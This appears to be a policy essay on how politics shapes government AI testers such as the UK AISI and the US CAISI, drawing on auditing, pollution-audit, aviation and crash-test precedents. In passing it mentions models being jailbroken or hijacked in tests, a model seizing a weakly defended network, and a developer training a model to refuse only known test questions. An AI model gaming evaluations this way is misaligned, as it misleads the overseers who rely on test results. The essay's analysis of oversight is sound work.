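Thresholds could provide some of the missing authority without certificates. In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that it hoped to define dangerous capability levels in advance, along with the test results that would show a model had reached one and that should trigger action. If Parliament approved such thresholds, AISI could report that a model had crossed one without vouching for the models that had not. It would then only have to determine whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, which is what its tests are best at.

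## Political control over government test results

Politicians can influence what a government tester tests, who leads it, what it publishes and how its findings are acted on. The damage varies, since a test that politicians chose for their own reasons can still give a true result, but a suppressed report leaves readers with nothing to check. Much of the American evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom probably had a side in the disputes they described.

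### What the testers examine

In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and changed its remit. It said the institute would concentrate on crime and threats to national security and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Five months earlier, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, had cautioned against framing the institute's role solely in terms of national security.

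Ministers made this change openly, and under the legitimacy argument, elected politicians should choose which dangers the institute looks for. The drawback is that people whom a biased model treats unfairly can't expect a warning from AISI. But voters can see what the institute has stopped looking for, and its new remit gave it no reason to report anything false about cyberattacks.

The American renaming in June 2025 came with a sharper political message. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint at the time that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. In his AI Action Plan a month later, President Trump told CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. Ro Khanna,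 the senior Democrat on a House committee concerned with China, quotes this instruction in a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

CAISI's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek followed in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* adds that the gaps were largest in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models were also far easier to hijack (by slipping them an outsider's instructions) and to jailbreak (by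 persuading them to ignore their safeguards). They repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

A sceptical reader has several reasons to suspect bias. The White House ordered this line of work to serve a national strategy, and CAISI's duties include defending American industry abroad. The report calls Chinese models "adversary AI", as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) points out. Its figures on cost and adoption measure commercial success and have little to do with danger. Lutnick immediately used the findings to call reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted", according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). Even the four-to-one ratio for party narratives is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%.

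These are reasons to check the scores, but they don't show that the scores are wrong. CAISI ran the models on the same benchmarks, which it named, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and try to repeat the work. CAISI's later reports also included some favorable findings. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, though still behind the leading American ones.

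CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release in June 2026. It matched an OpenAI model about six months older in general abilities and an Anthropic model about four months older in cyber abilities. An office that only wanted to belittle Chinese models would be unlikely to write this, but news that China is catching up is also useful to officials who want more money or tighter export controls.

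British testers also took part in one of these comparisons. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* examined Kimi K3, then Moonshot AI's latest model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models produced full exploits (attacks that let an intruder run any code on the target) in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none.

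People who care about the technological race will read this as an American lead. To a hospital's security manager, it means that the American models would be more dangerous in a criminal's hands, unless their safeguards held. The numbers support both readings, but a government that wants to advertise its industry's success may prefer the first. In the Chinese evaluations, politics clearly affected the choice of subject and the tone, but there is no good evidence that it affected the measurements.

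### Who leads the tester

Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, four days into his tenure as head of CAISI, and that people attributed this partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the White House asked Burns to resign and that some unnamed officials believed the feud with Anthropic was the reason.

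The Commerce Department's version is milder. In Mitchell's account, which also relies on unnamed sources, Burns was still onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The department could have justified choosing someone else by citing a conflict of interest. A director who had just left Anthropic would have overseen tests of its models and its competitors' models, and readers might have doubted the findings on both. But none of these accounts reports an official giving that reason. If the White House removed Burns to punish his former employer, his successors will have learned that their jobs depend on which companies the president likes. Good researchers from a disfavoured company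 might not apply, which would hurt CAISI's competence as well as its independence.

Fall left on 20 July 2026, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and an unnamed official there said the appointment had always been temporary. But when the department announced Fall in April, its spokesman called him "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. The words Mitchell quotes did not suggest that the appointment was temporary. The department gave no reason for his departure, according to Quartz (2026).

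Khanna wrote in the body of his letter that Fall had resigned, but in his first question to Lutnick he cited public reporting that the White House had "ousted" both men. The Associated Press also wrote in November that Fall had resigned. Fall could have resigned under pressure, but no named person has described any, so his departure is much weaker evidence of politicisation than Burns's.

In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was still doing the job as well as his own. A vacancy can be as useful to politicians as a loyal appointee, because an acting head has less standing to refuse their requests.

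### What the public gets to read

In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order. The deleted text contained no test results, so the public lost little information about the models' dangers, but it did lose an official record of which companies had agreed to what.

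A more serious instruction followed in June. According to the Hindustan Times article, White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new order, though CAISI could continue testing for the government's own use. The article's sources are again unnamed. In the statement the article quotes, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not dispute the claim, but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's plans and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

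The order, Executive Order 14409, contains no instruction to stop publishing. Its text in the Federal Register puts the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the new classified cyber assessments and requires them to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department. A May draft did not include the commerce secretary in the consultation, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

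The order is a poor justification for the halt. It deals with cyber capabilities, whereas the reported instruction covered CAISI's model assessments in general. The order also gave agencies 60 days to design the new process, and the White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was final. If officials had only wanted CAISI to stop publishing while the process was being designed, it could have resumed soon afterwards, but the Associated Press reported in November that it was still not publishing its research.

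The halt was not complete, though. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, also Chinese, appeared later that month. A policy of publishing results for foreign models but not domestic ones could easily mislead people, even if every published report were accurate.

Suppose a tester examines ten American and ten Chinese models and finds that four in each group are dangerous. If it publishes only the Chinese results, every report is accurate, but a hospital that reads them may switch to an American model and be no safer. Two reports are too few to show that the administration has adopted a policy of publishing only Chinese results. The Kimi K3 report also included results for American models, which looked more capable of attacks than the Chinese ones.

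Khanna's letter also cites press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had told CAISI to study. The letter asks whether CAISI will test for these in future. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI dropped the tests or only withheld the results.

Members of both parties complained about the silence. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and accepted its role in testing. He argued for publication on practical grounds, saying that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that American businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

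CAISI's openness before June depended on its leaders choosing to publish and on nobody stopping them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency about testing. When officials told CAISI to stop publishing, it had no legal duty to publish that it could cite in reply.

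### What officials do with a finding

In June 2026, Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved. Fall received a briefing on the models' technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested one of them a few days before Anthropic took it offline, but the results apparently had little influence. An outsider might still assume that CAISI's findings had led to the controls, because CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department.

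Senior politicians and their aides seem to have had much more influence than CAISI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised concerns about safety at Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent also got Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, interested in how Mythos could affect the financial system. Unnamed sources told Axios that Bessent and Cairncross were clashing over the response. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Fall's technical meetings with the company and officials took place after the department had imposed the controls.

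This reconstruction depends heavily on insiders' accounts, and CAISI's results may have mattered in a meeting that no source described. The politicians may also have made the right decision, since AISI had found that an earlier version of Mythos could take over a weakly defended network.

The public still can't judge the decision, because CAISI published no finding to compare it with. In Majone's German merger case, people could read the conclusion that the minister overruled. In the American case, nobody outside the government knows whether the tests supported the controls, contradicted them or were irrelevant to them. The same is true of the decision to relax the controls about two weeks later. Since CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, people may blame its scientists for a decision they did not make.

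### The move towards the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by the technology news site The Information that Reuters summarized and CNA carried. The move would bring CAISI closer to the people who make these decisions. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Both officials spoke to The Information anonymously, and Reuters could not immediately get a comment from either side.

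The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The two reports are consistent and may refer to the same plan, although the second describes an informal arrangement. Informal reporting is harder to hold to account than a formal transfer because Congress has no document showing who can give CAISI orders.

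The new reporting line could affect all four points. Someone who answers to Cairncross would find it harder to insist on testing a model he did not want tested, or on publishing a report he wanted to keep quiet. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. That fear is reasonable. The reports described here contain evidence of politicisation through appointments, silence and influence, but no case in which an official changed a CAISI result.

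Later news coverage has focused more on the companies' promises than on CAISI. In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that American officials had met developers to discuss the White House accord. The President's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, coordinates federal AI policy. The White House said the companies wanted the independent committee overseeing their internal controls to meet by 31 January 2027. If this private system grows while CAISI stays quiet, the public will depend mostly on what the companies' auditors are willing to publish.

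### The case for political control

Some of this control is defensible. Criminals could learn how to break into a network from a full report on how a model did it, and a ranking of models by hacking skill would show them which one to use. Test questions also lose their value if they leak, because a developer could train a model to answer them. AISI withholds some results for similar reasons. These are reasons to keep methods and dangerous details secret, but not to withhold every conclusion. AISI, for example, published its main results on Mythos Preview.

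Elected officials also have a right to direct government agencies. CAISI's scientists are unelected, and a president who thinks cyberattacks are a greater threat than biased answers can reasonably tell them to work on cyberattacks. Follesdal and Hix would object if an insulated office settled such questions alone. But the right to set an agency's priorities does not include a right to mislead the public about what it found, because voters can't hold officials responsible for ignoring a warning that those officials kept from them.

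A third defence is that closeness brings influence. Some people told the Associated Press that proximity to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI's experience partly supports this. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. Transformer credits AISI with more influence across government than CAISI has. These links could also let ministers pressure the institute, but AISI still publishes regularly, including about its own mistakes. A tester close to power can therefore be fairly open, at least under a government that tolerates openness.

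The dispute in Washington involved companies as well as scientists and politicians. OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI's power, according to the article in the Hindustan Times. The company may value CAISI's skill, or it may prefer to deal with a small civilian office it already has good relations with rather than security agencies that might delay its products. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the president, warned that overzealous testing by any office could hinder innovation. A tester that was free of ministers would still face pressure from companies if it depended on their goodwill.

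### Which legal protections would help

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several protections, and each would deal with a different part of the problem.

| Protection | What is tested | Who leads | What is published | What officials do with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statute that creates the tester and lists its tasks | Mostly protected | Not protected | Protected only if the statute requires publication | Not protected |
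| An arm's-length body with its own legal powers | Mostly protected | Partly protected | Partly protected | Not protected |
| Fixed terms for leaders | Little effect | Mostly protected | Indirect help | Not protected |
| A duty to publish, with a narrow security exception | Gaps become visible | Not protected | Mostly protected | Decisions become easier to judge |
| Repetition by another country's institute | Partly protected | Not protected | Partly protected | Little effect |

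The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would write CAISI into law, takes the first approach. Transformer argues that a statute would insulate the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill would also commission a study of whether CAISI needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST, perhaps to become a separate agency within the Commerce Department.

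A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, since a president can't repeal an act of Congress. If the statute listed the dangers CAISI has to test for, officials could not quietly drop one. But as Transformer describes it, the bill would mostly let CAISI continue its present work with more stability. The bill would not have kept Burns in his job, and it would not have stopped Cairncross from asking for silence unless it also required publication.

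The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January, and its supporters would then have to start again. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* notes that Democrats are set to take over Congress at that point. The letters from Khanna and Budd suggest that a new bill could attract support from both parties, but the president could still veto it.

The British plan for an arm's-length body, which a department funds but does not run from day to day, would go further. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute recommended that AISI have a basis in statute, operational freedom and a mandate to share relevant information with the public, and that political control over it be limited. The institute opposed making AISI a regulator because it thought companies and others would then trust AISI less as a technical adviser.

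The same paper warns that Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which sponsored the 2023 international poll on AI testing, was less effective because it never became independent as planned. AISI could go the same way, since it is still part of its department two years later. The paper's preferred example is the National Data Guardian, which is independent of the health department by law but only issues guidance. An arm's-length AISI could choose its tests and write its reports with less fear of ministers. Ministers would probably still appoint its head and set its budget, though, so its leadership would be only partly protected.

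A fixed term would protect the director more directly. If a director served for, say, five years and could be removed only for misconduct or incapacity, ministers could not dismiss them over an awkward report. In the United States this depends on the courts, because the 1935 ruling that allows such protection is under challenge. If the ruling is overturned, a weaker rule might still be allowed, under which the president could dismiss the director but would first have to give Congress written reasons.

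Neither rule would have worked perfectly in 2026. According to the Commerce Department, Burns had not finished joining when it chose someone else, so his term might not have begun. A fixed term also can't stop a director from resigning under pressure or make a government fill a vacancy. The law would have to protect a director from the moment of appointment and set a deadline for naming a successor.

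A duty to publish would probably do more for the tester's credibility than any of these, since publication affected confidence more than any other feature in the experiments on election audits. Deciding what to exempt is difficult. Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" would let officials decide what was possible, and under an order that classifies cyber benchmarking they could claim that almost nothing was. A narrow exception would cover details that an attacker could use, such as the steps of an attack. The tester would still have to publish the model's name, the date, the kind of danger it looked for and a short conclusion. Someone other than the minister, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee with security clearance, should decide disputed cases.

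The duty to publish would also have to cover both domestic and foreign models, or the government could publish selectively. Officials might respond by preventing a sensitive test from starting, or by leaving a report in draft for months. A public list of every test the institute begins, with a deadline for each report, would make it harder to delay reports, but it would not force anyone to begin a sensitive test. The duty therefore works best with a statute that lists the institute's tasks.

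Another country's institute can also repeat the tests, and no single government can silence both institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that CAISI had also evaluated. If CAISI had exaggerated its findings for political reasons, the British results could have exposed it. Shared methods make such comparisons easier, and NIST notes that an international network of institutes has published key practices for measuring and evaluating AI.

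This protection is weakest for unreleased American models, where readers need it most. AISI can test one only if the developer agrees and the American government doesn't object, whereas anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model. Britain and the United States also have similar interests concerning China, so their agreement on a Chinese model is less reassuring than agreement between rivals would be. A joint report such as the one on Kimi K3 is a weaker check than two separate tests, because the partners may make the same mistakes and either could delay publication.

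A second opinion could also come from within the country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres don't depend on developers for money and have secure facilities. But the Pentagon would choose them and already has contracts with them, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

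None of these protections would make officials follow a finding, and they shouldn't if elected politicians are supposed to decide how much danger is tolerable. The most useful rule at that stage would require a minister who restricts a model or lifts a restriction to publish the tester's main conclusion, state whether the decision follows it, and give reasons. Under this rule, Lutnick could still have imposed the same controls on Anthropic in June 2026, but Congress would have had a test result to question him about.

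## What other regulated fields show about public and private testers

Governments decided long ago who should inspect aircraft, power stations and company accounts. Some employ the inspectors themselves, while others license private inspectors whom the company chooses and pays. Their experience suggests when a public tester's findings deserve more trust than a private one's, and how a public tester can lose that trust.

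### When public bodies do the testing

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to work out which AI tests governments should run themselves. Their definition of "audit" includes evaluations, and they divide every audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. From the comparison they derive three steps for choosing the auditor.

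1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is more critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if a company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor has to see sensitive information. Critical audits need an auditor whom the company neither chooses nor pays.
2. Ask who has the staff, skill and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms, which can expand faster than a government office.
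3. Pick the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven conditions. Four of these make up criticality, and the other three are market concentration, the rarity of the skills and public attention.

| Regime | Average score | Stages in which the public body takes part | Public audit staff, scaled to an industry of $25 billion |
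|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | All three | 600–900 |
| Medical software and devices | 2.29 | All three | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three | No estimate |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two | No estimate |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Developing rules only | 250–400 |
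| Securities ratings | 1.50 | Developing rules only | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing rules only | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing rules only | Under 30 |

Public bodies tend to do more of the testing where mistakes are dangerous and a few large companies dominate. They leave more to private auditors where there are many products and the harm is limited. For example, no regulator could examine every new radio device, and few people would be hurt if a bad one reached the market.

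For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for critical risks when those tests require sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Under their proposal, private firms supervised by public bodies would run standardised tests that need only ordinary access to the model, and would do most audits of a developer's management and security. They estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of audit staff. AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, would be at the bottom of that range, and CAISI, with perhaps 30, well below it.

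Even for critical audits, private auditors satisfy the first step of the reasoning if a public body appoints them. The recommendation therefore supports state testing less strongly than it first appears to.

### How much nine cases can support

Stein and colleagues describe who audits each industry but acknowledge that they did not measure how well the auditing works. They assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's strengths fit the industry's conditions. But a government may inspect nuclear plants itself because of a past accident, or because the experts already worked for the state. If so, the pattern shows how governments behave, and copying it would repeat their mistakes as well as their successes.

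The scores are also rough. The researchers judged how uncertain an industry's risks were partly by counting pages of international standards, and public attention by counting Google News results. Their scores for AI run from 1.7 to 2.86 because they did not know how severe its risks would be. The low end is below the score for power grids, where the public body only helps to write the rules, and the high end is above the score for nuclear plants. The comparison therefore can't settle how much testing the state should do, because people who disagree about how dangerous frontier models are will draw opposite conclusions from the same nine cases.

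The staffing estimate has similar problems. The researchers divided each regulator's audit staff by the industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024. For nuclear cybersecurity, the appendix gives 36 staff and a market of about $0.36 billion, or 100 people per billion dollars, but the table gives 66.67. The estimate would also rise whenever AI companies raised their prices, even if they released no new models. As a check, the researchers asked 11 specialists how many people each kind of test would need. For the most demanding tests of a single model, the answers ranged from 10 to 100 people for a month.

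"Hundreds" is therefore only a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude. The comparison is most useful as a list of conditions to check, and several of them hold for frontier models: there are few developers, the test results can be dangerous to publish, and the methods are immature. The comparison contains no evidence on whether people believe public auditors more.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

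A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much stronger evidence on what makes an auditor honest. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a different arrangement, which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator tested in 473 plants, most of them textile factories.

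The researchers put about half of the plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
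- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeated ones earned more.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated the auditors' readings at plants under the old rules. For soot and dust in the air, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements alone would usually cost, so some auditors had probably invented their readings.

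Under the new rules, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%. The earlier calculation of what a reassuring report is worth can be roughly repeated with these data. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but only about 56% were. If they never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, about a third of their reports of compliance were false. Under the new rules, that share falls to about 8%.

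Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement therefore cannot have come from better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The share of plants within the legal limit hardly changed.

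Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the effect might fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. The results still persuaded the regulator to make random assignment a requirement in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and to adopt fixed fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, and 3ie helped to fund the trial, so both organisations have an interest in reporting success.

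### Who picks and pays the tester

The auditors in Gujarat were private firms both before and after the reform. They became more honest because the plants could no longer choose, pay or drop them, and because somebody repeated their work. The trial therefore supports taking the choice of tester away from the developer, which a government can do without running any tests itself.

This weakens the case for the White House accord of September 2026, under which AI companies hire their own outside auditors. Plants under Gujarat's old rules also hired their own auditors, but with safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, a third of their assurances that plants were complying may have been false. AI auditors might have more to lose from a scandal than Gujarat's small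 audit firms did, but those who expect them to behave differently should have to provide the evidence.

A second trial by the same economists suggests that adding state inspections may achieve little by itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected some plants and chose the targets of the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a model that the inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. So the regulator's staff had useful knowledge of where to inspect, even though their information on pollution was poor. A government AI tester might likewise add most by deciding which models and dangers to examine more closely. But neither trial compared public and private auditors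 doing the same job, so neither shows which would be more accurate.

Several features of the Gujarat reform would be hard to copy for AI. Random assignment needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test a frontier model well. A new tester might also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client is expensive, as in financial accounting, and longer assignments would make sense for AI testing too.

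The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, although around 30% of the plants failed to submit one in a given year. A developer that lets testers in voluntarily could refuse the tester it was assigned.

The repeat measurement is the hardest part for AI testing to copy. Two laboratories that measure the soot from the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a large gap suggests that one of them cheated or was careless. If two AI testers disagree about a model's ability to attack a network, one may have given the model better tools. A bonus for matching the second tester's result could then reward imitation. Until testing methods settle, people who repeat AI tests would do better to check whether the first tester's records support its conclusions than to compare scores.

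### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aircraft safety ranks near the top of the nine regimes for public involvement, but the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has long let manufacturers do much of the checking. Certain Boeing employees, whom Boeing pays, approve parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 FAA staff who do audit work, and assign only about 226 of them to supervising manufacturers and others who hold delegated powers. (They got the smaller number by splitting a division evenly among its six tasks, so it is very approximate.)

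Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor led new flight-control software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. Later in 2019, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate.

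The FAA lost standing abroad within days of the Boeing 737 MAX's second crash. China grounded the aircraft the day after the crash and the European Union the day after that, while the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019. Foreign regulators had usually accepted much of the FAA's work on American aircraft, but Europe's regulator now insisted on approving the design changes itself and flew its own tests. It cleared the aircraft to fly again in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA had.

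In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and began returning part of that job only in September 2025.

The FAA's own engineers might not have caught the fault even if they had done all the checks. But the agency had approved work that it did not fully understand, and when the work proved bad, people stopped trusting what it said about the aircraft. A government that certified private AI assessors, as OpenAI has proposed, would run the same risk if it lacked the staff to tell good assessments from bad ones.

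Aviation also resembles AI in having few manufacturers, who know far more about their products than outsiders do. This makes it both tempting and dangerous for governments to delegate testing to them. Unsettled test methods would increase the danger, because a supervisor can more easily spot a skipped step in an agreed procedure.

The comparison fits AISI's present work less well. The FAA can demand evidence and ground an aircraft, and passengers can take its certificate as assurance that the aircraft is safe to fly. AISI has no such powers and refuses to certify models, so a disaster involving a model it had tested would not break any promise it had made. It would still embarrass AISI, especially if the developer had advertised the test.

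Europe's response to the 737 MAX gives some support to the idea of a second institute abroad, because a regulator with its own engineers could refuse to accept the FAA's assessment. But Europe could also ban the plane from its airspace until it was satisfied, while AISI can't keep an American model out of Britain.

### Two kinds of crash test

American car buyers can consult two sets of crash tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, has run a testing programme for consumers since the late 1970s and awards up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that car insurers fund, has published its own ratings since 1995. Carmakers advertise good results from both and redesign cars that do badly. They probably wouldn't pay to advertise ratings that buyers ignored, though this is only indirect evidence of public trust.

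The nonprofit has sometimes been the tougher of the two. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier, and just 3 of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars did acceptably or better. The test exposed a weakness that the government's tests did not cover, and manufacturers then strengthened their designs without any order from the state.

Insurers fund the institute, which helps explain why people can believe its ratings. They pay when their customers are hurt, so they lose money if a dangerous car gets a good rating. They have a stake in the results, but it mostly favours accurate tests. The federal programme pays private laboratories to run its crash tests. Both programmes are credible because the carmaker doesn't choose the laboratory or pay for a favourable result, which fits the evidence from Gujarat.

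The case shows that a government tester and a nonprofit can both be credible, and that each can make up for gaps in the other's work. It counts equally against the view that only the state can speak with authority about a dangerous product and the view that people will automatically dismiss a government's ratings.

Cars are much easier to test independently than frontier models, though. Both programmes can buy a car from a dealer, so the manufacturer can't refuse them. AI testers can buy access to a model once it is on sale, but by then the public is already exposed to it. Crash testers can also compare their ratings with deaths on the road, and the insurance institute's own research has found that drivers of well-rated cars are less likely to die in frontal crashes. There is no comparable record yet of whether AI models that do well in tests cause less harm.

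AI testing also lacks a funder with the insurers' incentives. Companies that insure businesses against cyberattacks might become one, because they would pay for some of the damage, but much of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people with no such insurance.

Some carmakers evidently responded to the new test by improving the side of the car that the institute was known to test. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs that had done well when the driver's corner hit the barrier and tested the passenger's corner. Only one did equally well. An AI developer could likewise train a model to refuse the dangerous requests in a well-known test while it still answered similar ones, which is another reason for testers to keep some questions secret.

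### How a public body loses belief

On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report. The report also cut the earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said, without offering evidence, that the figures had been rigged to make him look bad. Revisions are normal because many employers answer the bureau's survey late, although these were unusually large.

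The dismissal gave people reason to doubt even an accurate report of strong job growth, because they would know the previous head had lost her job after bad news.

McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law allowed the president to remove her before it ended. A fixed term for the head of an AI tester would therefore be of little use without limits on dismissal.

The bureau had protections that AI testers lack. It publishes on a timetable set well in advance, its methods are decades old and public, and economists can compare its figures with private payroll data and tax records. Outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing if someone distorted the numbers for long, but hardly anyone could detect a distorted report on an unreleased model. After a political dismissal, such as the removal of CAISI's head in April 2026, an AI tester could therefore lose credibility faster and find it harder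 to prove that its work was still sound.

Trust in American health agencies has fallen further. KFF, a health research organisation, found that the share of adults who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to give reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 57% in July 2025 and 50% in September 2025. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In August the White House fired the CDC's director, less than a month after she took office.

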